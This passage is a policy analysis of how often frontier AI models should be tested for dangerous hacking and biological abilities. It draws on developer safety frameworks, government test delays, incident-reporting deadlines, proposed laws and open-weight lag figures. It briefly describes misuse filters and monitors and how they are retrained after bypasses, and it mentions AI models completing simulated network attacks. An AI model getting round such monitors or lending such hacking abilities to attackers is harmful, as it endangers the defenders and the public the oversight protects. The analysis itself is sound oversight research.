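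Cloud companies know even less, because they usually see who rented which chips but not what the customer's model is writing. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that they verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs that might produce models useful for cyberattacks. A threshold for large training runs would miss most conversion. The retraining attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 34 chip-hours, and each of Epoch AI's Firefox exploits cost about $1,000 in computing, an amount that is hard to tell apart from ordinary business use.

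Identity checks would be more useful after an attack, when investigators could ask who had rented the machine it came from. They would not help if the attackers had hijacked the machine or used a model small enough to run at home.

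## How often do developers and governments check now?

AI developers began publishing schedules for testing dangerous abilities in 2023, and at first based them on both computing power and time. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute had risen fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing, adopting it doubles the effective compute. Anthropic included the three-month limit because a model can also improve through fine-tuning and better tools, without a new training run.

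OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at each doubling of effective compute. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at each sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both schedules limit how much a model can change between tests, but neither depends on how soon somebody could misuse it.

If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, a *k*-fold rise takes

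12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months.

In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computing and threefold from better algorithms. If AI doubled the pace of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. The table converts the three companies' early rules into months at both rates.

| Rise that triggers a test | At 9-fold growth a year | At 81-fold growth a year |
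|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A rule that ties checks to effective compute requires more frequent checks when progress speeds up, unlike the IAEA's fixed goals. But it works only while effective compute is a good indicator of what models can do.

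### Leaving room for progress between tests

A model can pass one test and become dangerous before the next, so developers set the warning threshold below the capability level that worries them. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. Anthropic's original buffer was a sixfold rise in effective compute, larger than the fourfold rise between tests.

Suppose a model passes a test just short of setting off the alarm, so it needs slightly more than a sixfold rise to become dangerous. The next test comes after a fourfold rise and sets off the alarm, when the model is a 1.5-fold rise from the dangerous level. The developer then has about 2.2 months to analyse the result and respond before the model reaches that level if growth is ninefold a year, or 1.1 months if it is 81-fold.

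If models are tested only at fixed intervals, the speed of progress determines how much of the buffer is used up between tests. In six months, effective compute rises threefold at the slower rate, well within a sixfold buffer. At the faster rate it rises ninefold, and a model that passed one test could be well past the dangerous level before the next.

Anthropic found the idea hard to apply. Reviewing its first year in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict with confidence how much further training would improve a model's abilities, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests had also left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. If testers underestimate a model, the actual buffer is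 smaller than they intended.

The same review led Anthropic to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. The company had finished its latest tests three days late and said the extra time had improved them.

Under the inspectors' rule, the interval *T* and the analysis time *A* must together fit within the conversion time, so slower analysis calls for more frequent checks. Anthropic instead lengthened *T* because *A* was long. That is defensible if rushed tests miss abilities that careful ones find. But it means Anthropic based the six-month interval on how long good testing takes, without anyone asking how long misuse would take.

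Later revisions relied less on fixed numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped the twofold rule and applied instead to each leading model the company planned to release. Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold and three-month rules in its February 2025 revision, but said it might test more often if faster progress made its buffer inadequate. This keeps the reasoning behind a buffer, but outsiders can no longer check whether a test is late.

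### Anthropic's schedule since 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

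Anthropic's new schedule applies to reports rather than tests. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report describes the models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic still publishes system cards with test results when it releases new models.

Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in chemical and biological weapons, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research. The second is when it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

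The 30-day clock does not start just because an internal model has become better at helping people make biological weapons. This makes sense for misuse by customers, who do not have access to the model yet, but a thief might get access. Anthropic could still analyse the model voluntarily.

None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking. They cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in important settings, and automated research. Anthropic deals with other risks through its usage policy and separate research, so the omission does not mean that it ignores hacking. But hacking has the best measurements of how fast misuse can follow a release, and this schedule does not use them.

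For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry have measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations of its rules. It doesn't give a number for "quickly", just as the nuclear agreement doesn't give one for "timely". The company also plans to identify the most worrying routes to new kinds of weapon and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them early. This work resembles the IAEA's analysis of paths to a bomb and could produce the missing numbers.

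Outside checks on the schedule are limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its procedures. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report's content only if the report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. The policy also introduced a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company says these are not "hard commitments".

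Anthropic checks how people use its models much more often than it checks what the models can do. Its plans from 2024 describe filters that examine an answer while the model is still writing it, slower monitors that review exchanges afterwards, and a procedure for quickly retraining the filters when someone bypasses them. For a closed model, then, the time between checks on use is close to zero.

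### Developers that publish their weights

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Leading open-weight developers do not appear to have published a fixed testing interval. Meta's February 2025 framework ties its assessments to stages in a model's development. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, agreeing to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

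Checking on a repeating schedule would help developers of open-weight models less, because if they discover a dangerous ability after release, they can only warn people. Their safety buffer therefore has to last indefinitely and cover whatever outsiders might add through fine-tuning, better tools or more computing time.

That can be a great deal, as the effect of extra tokens in the Lyptus study showed. One way to deal with this is to try adding the improvements before release, as OpenAI's testers did when they tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. This test does not have to run at fixed intervals, but it has to be repeated for each new set of weights, and a single attempt cannot cover methods not yet invented.

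### How long government tests take

Government institutes test open-weight models after release but publish no schedule for these tests. The table gives the dates for Z.ai's two 2026 models, with the delay counted from the day the weights became public.

| Model | Weights public | Institute | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | AISI (UK) | Second half of July | About 30–45 days |
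| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI (US) | 17 July or later | At least 31 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 2 October | 108 days |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | CAISI (US) | 17 September | About 20 days |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | About 63 days |

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, but it includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it cannot have come out before then. AISI published its results in July and mentioned that Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights at the end of the month. Moonshot launched that model on 16 July, so AISI probably published in the second half of the month. AISI does not appear to have published an assessment of GLM-5.3.

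In the inspectors' terms, a release triggers the check, so *T* is close to zero and the whole delay is *A*. That delay ranged from about three weeks to more than fifteen. Officials presumably saw results before the public, so their delay was shorter, but nobody has published how much shorter. Companies and hospitals that had to prepare for the model depended on the publication date.

Part of the delay comes from testing the model properly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The Japanese institute's near-failure with GLM-5.3 shows why such precautions matter.

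CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place and did not test versions with the refusals removed. To test misuse more realistically, evaluators would have to adapt the model first, which would add time.

The institutes can test faster if they accept less certainty. The British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 before the end of July, within about two weeks of its launch, but called the assessment preliminary. A developer could also shorten the delay by giving testers early access. If Z.ai had let an institute as fast as CAISI test GLM-5.3 alongside its security partners, and had released the model about a week later, the results could have come out on the day of release.

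### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The law is more precise about when developers must report incidents than about when they must run tests. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, specifies this in days for companies that sign it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act set their own deadlines.

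| Rule | What has happened | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
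| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU code, a company must also update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The EU duty to report has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could impose fines from August 2026. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and no leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories. A company that has not signed must still report without undue delay, but the code's numbers do not bind it. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

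Developers who publish a model's weights must still follow these rules. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under SB 53, letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it. Under the EU code, however, developers no longer have to protect a model's weights once they have published them, because the weights are no longer secret.

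But these deadlines do little for open-weight models, because they generally start when the company learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. Z.ai might never learn that GLM-5.3 was involved in an attack, and then no deadline would start.

The deadline for reporting stolen weights has a similar weakness, because it starts only when the developer discovers the theft. If discovery took 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, and the developer then reported within the code's five days, regulators would hear about the theft by day 127. Halving the time to discovery would bring that report forward by two months, compared with two and a half days for halving the deadline.

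California's definition is narrower still, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered the theft the next morning, with months left to prepare, would have no duty under this provision to tell the state. The reporting duty therefore starts too late for a detection timeline, since a report is most useful before anyone is hurt.

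Some legal duties recur on a schedule. Under the EU code, companies update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Because these summaries cover models inside the company, officials could learn of a danger before release.

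CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on regulation based on safety frameworks that companies write and publish. SB 53 takes this approach and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A testing interval that a company chose for itself can therefore become enforceable, which gives the company a reason not to choose a demanding one. Anthropic documents its SB 53 compliance separately, so its three-to-six-month Risk Reports are not automatically required by law.

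### Proposals in Washington

By early December 2026, three serious bills on the most advanced AI models were before Congress, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. Under all three, an event would trigger the main check, and stronger state laws would remain in place.

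The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. It is the only one of the three that could catch a dangerous ability while outsiders could get it only by theft. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities.

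Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July, promising "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

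Hashim considers timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, they could catch up with today's closed models, and then at least once more with newer ones, before the evaluators started work.

A check before release would work best for open-weight models, but an American regulator could enforce it far more easily against an American company than against the Chinese companies that develop most of the leading open models.

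Another federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The suspension could cover the Californian and New York deadlines, depending on how courts interpret that description. The draft's federal testing programme would be voluntary.

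The White House has relied on voluntary promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 it published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These dates are for setting up oversight, and how often the auditors then check a model could matter more.

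### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on AI that improves AI, which would require developers to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, although safety and security work may go ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Another of these steps is to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

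The wait would give people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. Neither figure appears to be based on measurements of how long that takes. The government tests of Z.ai's models offer a rough comparison. No institute published results on either model within 14 days. A 90-day wait would have been long enough for CAISI's test of GLM-5.3 and for the two British and Japanese tests that took less than three months.

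The waiting period affects misuse only indirectly. A company could still sell the model to the public, or publish its weights, while it waited to use the model in its own research. The wait might delay the next dangerous ability, which would give defenders longer to deal with the current one. A competitor that did not wait would reduce that benefit, and Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

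Two other parts of the plan bear more directly on misuse. Amodei wants a risk assessment each time a leading model enters training or internal use, and mandatory tests whose results could block training as well as release. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause ends when the company judges that this condition has been met, so it doesn't have to guess in advance how many days the work will take.

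### What the intervals are based on

None of the intervals in force or under discussion is based on a measurement of how quickly a model can be misused. The early testing rules tied testing to a model's progress, and Anthropic moved to six months because of its testers' needs. The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident. California's 24-hour rule is closest to the nuclear reasoning, because it applies when death or serious injury is imminent and there may still be time to prevent it.

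AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag is one of the measurements needed to set such an interval. AISI says it will continue to evaluate models but gives no date for the next measurement.

| Interval | Trigger | Basis | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold effective compute; 3 months, later 6 (Anthropic, 2023–2025) | Progress in training; calendar | Change between tests; time needed to test well | Voluntary; replaced in 2026 |
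| Sixfold effective compute; 3 months of fine-tuning (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Progress in training and fine-tuning | Change between tests | Voluntary; dropped in 2025 |
| 3–6 months (Anthropic's Risk Reports) | Calendar | No derivation given | Voluntary |
| 30 days (Anthropic's extra analysis) | Finding that an internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research | No derivation given | Voluntary |
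| About 20–108 days (government tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) | Release of the weights | How long the work took | No published deadline |
| 6 months (EU Code, updated model reports) | Calendar | Regular review | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| 3 months, or another reasonable schedule (SB 53, internal-use summaries) | Calendar | Regular review | In force |
| 2, 5, 10 or 15 days (EU Code) | Company learns of its model's part in an incident | Type of incident | Voluntary code under a binding law |
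| 24 hours or 15 days (SB 53) | Company discovers an incident | Whether death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | Company learns of an incident | Prompt notice to the state | From 1 January 2027 |
| Before release (MONITOR), or before internal or external use (SAFE AI) | A new advanced model | The model's danger | Proposed |
| 14 days (Anthropic) | End of training of a model that advances the frontier | Pace of AI-assisted research | Voluntary |
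| 60–90 days (Amodei) | A significantly more capable model | Pace of AI-assisted research | Proposed |

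## What checking schedule do these times imply?

Enough times now exist to try the nuclear inspectors' calculation on AI, at least roughly. With the response included, the interval between tests (*T*), the analysis (*A*) and the response (*R*) must together fit within the open-weight lag (*L*), the adaptation time (*C*) and the time to harm (*H*):

*T* + *A* + *R* ≤ *L* + *C* + *H*,

so the longest interval that still prevents the first harm is

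*T* = *L* + *C* + *H* − *A* − *R*.

If the result is zero or negative, no testing interval is short enough, and one of the other terms has to change. The cases below use published figures where they exist. They illustrate the rule and are not recommendations, because several of the figures come from a single test or incident.

### Before open models catch up

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability. The low end of AISI's estimate gives a lag of four months. Allow one month for analysis, which is between the 20 and 63 days that government institutes took over GLM-5.3. Allow two months for defensive work, about as long as the people fixing PHP2Shell had before the details leaked. Adaptation time is zero, because GLM-5.3 hardly needed any, and counting no time to harm leaves a margin for error. Then

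*T* = 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 month.

Someone would have to test the leading closed models every month, because the work that follows a test takes three of the four months.

Testers could meet a monthly limit without running twelve full evaluations a year. They could test each new model when it arrives and retest it only after the developer changes it or somebody finds a better way to use it. Going by the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 became public 84 days apart, so a monthly test of that company's public models would often repeat the last one. Measured lags start at the closed model's release, so if the developer finishes testing before then and tells defenders at once, defenders have the whole four months for their work.

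The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the starting case | Longest interval between tests |
|---|---|
| None (*L* = 4 months, *A* = 1, *R* = 2) | 1 month |
| Lag of 7 months, the top of AISI's range | 4 months |
| Lag of 64 days, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro | None; about 4 weeks short |
| Analysis in 20 days | About 6 weeks |
| Analysis in 63 days | None; 2 days short |
| Response in 1 month | 2 months |
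| Response in 3 months | Zero; only continuous testing would do |
| One month between having the model and causing harm | 2 months |
| Weights stolen on the first day | None; 3 months short |

The testing interval is very sensitive to the estimate of the lag. AISI's range for the lag is three months wide, three times the length of the interval derived from it. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 would allow three or four months between tests. But Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack once, about three months after GPT-5.5 was released, and a three-month lag would reduce the interval to zero.

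*How far behind are open models?* also points out a bias that makes measured lags look longer than they are. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so the first closed model to pass a threshold is more likely to have had a lucky result, which sets the start of the lag too early. A planner who follows the IAEA in preparing for the fast case would use the short end of the range.

### Once the weights are public

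After a release, the lag is zero and only adaptation and time to harm remain. If analysis takes 20 days and defensive work takes two months, defenses will be ready in time only if the first harm comes at least 81 days after release, even when testing starts on release day. Sexual deepfakes have appeared within a day or two. The estimate for GLM-5.3 is five weeks, if it contributed to the autumn's attacks at all, and that is still more than six weeks too short.

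The decisive check has to come before the developer publishes the weights, because a later one would be too late to prevent the first harm from such models. By the same figures, it should start about 81 days before release. A planner willing to rely on five weeks between release and harm could start it 46 days before release.

Actual waits have been much shorter. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Those 11 days are enough for a quick test. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of the earlier Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before its weights were due. But two months of defensive work starting on 23 July would have ended on 22 September, eight weeks after the weights were due.

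People can therefore learn what is coming during a wait of a week or two, but they won't have time to prepare. The wait prevents harm only if the developer can change its decision after a bad result, for example by postponing the release or weakening the model first.

Biology may allow more time between checks. If a novice needed six months of laboratory work, testing took one month, and DNA suppliers took two months to tighten their screening, checks could be up to three months apart, even after release. But the six-month figure is invented, and a skilled group might need far less time.

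Released models are still worth retesting. Toner worries that new techniques may suddenly make them much better at hacking, so the time to retest is when such a technique appears, regardless of the schedule.

### When the fix starts the clock

In the patch gap, nobody has to discover the danger, because time is counted from the publication of the fix. The condition therefore no longer includes testing and analysis times and becomes *R* ≤ *C*, meaning that users must have the fix before an attacker can finish an exploit. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 took 12 hours at its fastest and had at most 48 hours.

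If fixes become public at random times and users install each new version immediately, a fix in a browser with weekly updates waits three and a half days on average to reach users. The table gives the share of fixes that would wait longer than the attack takes.

| New version ships | Attack takes 12 hours | Attack takes 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 93% | 71% |
| Every two days | 75% | 0% |
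| Every day | 50% | 0% |
| Every 12 hours | 0% | 0% |

Moving from weekly to daily updates would solve the problem for a 48-hour attack but only half solve it for a 12-hour one. Users also take time to install updates, so the true shares are all higher than these.

Ament and colleagues recommend three changes: keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the public version faster, and avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. The first is the most powerful, since it could cut the wait almost to zero without more frequent releases. It is also the hardest for open-source projects, which do much of their work in public, and PHP2Shell showed that a secret shared among several companies can leak. When source code is private, attackers can start once the update ships, because AI can increasingly work out a fix from the finished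 program. The only delay left to shorten is the time users take to install the update.

### Why a fixed schedule goes out of date

If analysis and response take three months, AISI's 2025 lag of six to ten months allowed three to seven months between tests, and its 2026 lag of four to seven months allowed only one to four. In 2025, a government could have used the upper part of the range to justify testing every six months, but by 2026 six months was longer than even the top of the range.

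The midpoint of AISI's range fell by two and a half months in roughly a year. At that rate, the one month of slack in the starting case would disappear in about five months, so planners would have to recalculate at least that often.

The lag may not keep shrinking, though. Epoch AI's average for general ability has risen slightly. Raschka, who also measures general ability, counts 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Those figures show no steady trend, but the lag often changes by a month or more from one model to the next, which is enough to make a schedule with one month to spare too slow.

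Cost changes faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, slowing to 32 percent a quarter two years after a model first reaches the score. At the early rate, the cost would fall by about 75 percent during a four-month lag.

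*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. The table applies each rate to the $1,000 of computing used in one Firefox attack.

| Fall in cost | Cost of the same attack a year later |
|---|---|
| 4.7-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, two years after a level is reached) | $213 |
| 5- to 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | $100–200 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $77 |
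| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, just after a level is reached) | $13 |

Nobody has shown that the cost of hacking follows benchmark prices, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading their figures as exact. The estimate also covers the cost of running a model, not training one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the largest savings have come in running finished models, so the table can't be used to lower the estimated cost of a million-dollar retraining attack.

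The timing rule omits cost, which affects who can attack and how often they can try. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, someone who can afford only one attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. If the price falls 13-fold, the same money buys 13 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 75 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. An ability that testers reasonably dismissed as unreliable can therefore become dependable within a year, even if the model's weights don't change.

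A fixed schedule also works badly when capabilities jump. The Decoder reports that the length of hacking task that models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, which means it grows by 13 percent in a month and slightly more than doubles in six. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, so a single release brought more progress than the trend would in a six-month interval. A new model should therefore trigger a test, however recent the last one was.

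The schedule also has to include time for building harder tests, because models outgrow the existing ones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network the UK institute had built. Once the best models complete a test, it can still show when open models reach that level, but it can't detect the next advance.

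### Restrict access, slow adaptation or prepare?

People who accept all these times can still disagree about which term to change. One group wants governments to test models and keep dangerous ones from being published, which would lengthen *L*. Another hopes to lengthen *C* by making published models harder to misuse. A third expects abilities to spread anyway and wants to shorten *R*.

The case for restriction is that developers permanently lose control of a model once they publish it, and no later test can make up for that if misuse begins within weeks. AISI also lists the benefits of open models that organisations would lose under restriction: keeping their data private, adapting a model to their own work and relying on a version nobody can change or retire.

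Toner's 2025 essay is the best-known argument against indefinite restriction. It responds to a proposal to track advanced chips, lock down weights and build protections into models so that malicious people could never get dangerous abilities. Toner accepts the danger but distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the strongest models at the time, from those that target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can find the huge computing clusters that train frontier models. But misuse by terrorists and criminals depends on fixed abilities, which become harder to contain every year.

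The alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the time before a known ability spreads, to prepare. For hacking, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models into defensive tools before attackers get similar models, and planning for recovery from large attacks. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for materials, faster outbreak detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner describes these as a non-specialist's sketches.

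Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay open releases of new abilities by months or years, which increases *L*, and forecasters and testers can identify a dangerous ability earlier. In the starting case, *T* + *A* is two months, so defenders learn of the danger two months after the closed model's release. If a reliable forecast came two months before the release, they would have six months to respond rather than two. Better forecasting could therefore add more time than any change to the testing schedule.

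Toner says this strategy can fail if the buffer is too short, infrastructure operators cannot change in time, or several new dangers arrive at once. The argument covers only misuse, not AI systems that escape human control. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reaches a similar position by considering the growing number of developers. As more of them become able to build advanced models, controlling how the models spread becomes less feasible, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

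*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects instead that restriction moves risk to places where nobody can see it. It predicts that people who lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. It cites an American investigation into the smuggling of at least $160 million in advanced chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Restriction would hurt countries without large data centres most, because downloading a trained model is often their only way to run advanced AI independently.

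The evidence shows that people evade bans on chips and chatbots, but it doesn't cover a case where developers hold back a few dangerous models for several months while older open models stay available. Such a delay seems much less likely than a ban to drive ordinary users elsewhere. The paper concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme abilities.

The paper proposes building checks into AI chips that would log large training runs and report compliance at regular intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its abilities but keep running. This could help oversee large developers, but it is poorly suited to detecting misuse because, according to the paper, removing a model's protections takes a negligible amount of computing. Logging only runs above a threshold would miss that work, and older chips would have no such checks.

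Moonshot tried the second approach, making the published model less useful to attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier says the company was unusually frank about how it measured and cut the model's ability to write exploits, but notes that no outsider could check the figures before Moonshot released the weights.

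A weakened model can still be strong. Ament and colleagues wrote six days after the announcement that early benchmark data suggested K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack. Others may also be able to train the missing skill back in, and nobody appears to have published how long that would take. If it took a month, the rule would allow an extra month. Filtering training data may achieve more for biology, at least against attacks that use few resources. The gain for hacking is limited while GLM-5.3 remains available in its original form. Weakening open models also takes a tool away from defenders who use them.

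Staged release delays general access while defenders prepare. Fasano and colleagues credit Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview with a 20-week head start, seven weeks longer than the three months assumed above for analysis and response. Yet attackers were still finding serious flaws to exploit in October. Two months may be enough to fix one program, but not to fix thousands of flaws and install the repairs on everyone's machines.

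The benefits of staged release also depend on who gets early access. A large software company can use an early model to search its own code for flaws, but a small hospital gains nothing until its suppliers ship a fix and somebody installs it. The case for staged release is stronger when the defenders can also deliver fixes quickly.

These positions are less opposed than the debate suggests. Toner thinks many supporters of nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to Toner's own view. The times measured so far support such a delay. Releasing a model without preparation looks reckless when it can cause harm within weeks, but the measured times give little reason to think a restriction could hold for many years.

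### Cost, false alarms and foreign developers

At AISI's figure of $85 in computing per run, ten runs on a simulated network cost $850 per model. Testing five models every month would cost about $51,000 a year for that network. The people who build the tests, check the logs and advise defenders probably cost far more, though AISI gives no figure for them. A government short of such specialists would do better to test fewer models quickly than to test all of them late.

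Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a dangerous ability, the rate in the earlier plutonium plant example. Testing twice a year would produce at least one false alarm in about 10 percent of years, and testing monthly would do so in about 46 percent. If testers confirmed every alarm with a second, independent test, the figure for monthly testing would fall to about 3 percent. But the second test takes time, and it won't help if both tests share the same fault.

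Warnings can also describe a model's abilities correctly but misjudge the damage it will cause. Lambert thinks the warnings about Mythos Preview led the public and the US government to see the model as a weapon. Lambert sees reports of overworked incident responders as a sign of "the system working" and expects people to muddle through by fixing urgent problems. If officials treat every warning as an emergency, companies may start to ignore them.

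The right response to a warning depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Fixing software and tightening DNA screening are worthwhile even if the warning proves exaggerated, so one credible test can justify starting them. Blocking a release deprives many people of a useful model, so it should require stronger evidence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that overly detailed rules cause false positives and compliance costs, which push users toward unsupervised alternatives. It recommends that such rules expire unless governments renew them. An expiry date would also suit a testing schedule based on last year's lag.

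Developers abroad can ignore the schedule. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best Chinese open model matched a closed model that was 93 days old, while the best American one matched a closed model that was 177 days old. Open models would still have trailed closed ones by about three months if the United States had stopped all American open releases, and by about six months if China had stopped all Chinese ones. These figures are for general ability, but they show why an American rule on open weights would give defenders little extra time by itself.

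The schedule can still work as a plan for defenders. A government doesn't need a foreign developer's consent to test closed models at home, estimate when open ones will catch up, and start preparing. It can also test a foreign model as soon as the developer offers it as a service, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. But it can't order a delay if the results are alarming.

Cooperation might fill part of that gap. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and members of both delegations have written about whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups. Both governments have a reason to cooperate, since criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese companies too. Moonshot's decision to weaken its model suggests a Chinese developer may take some precautions without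 a treaty.

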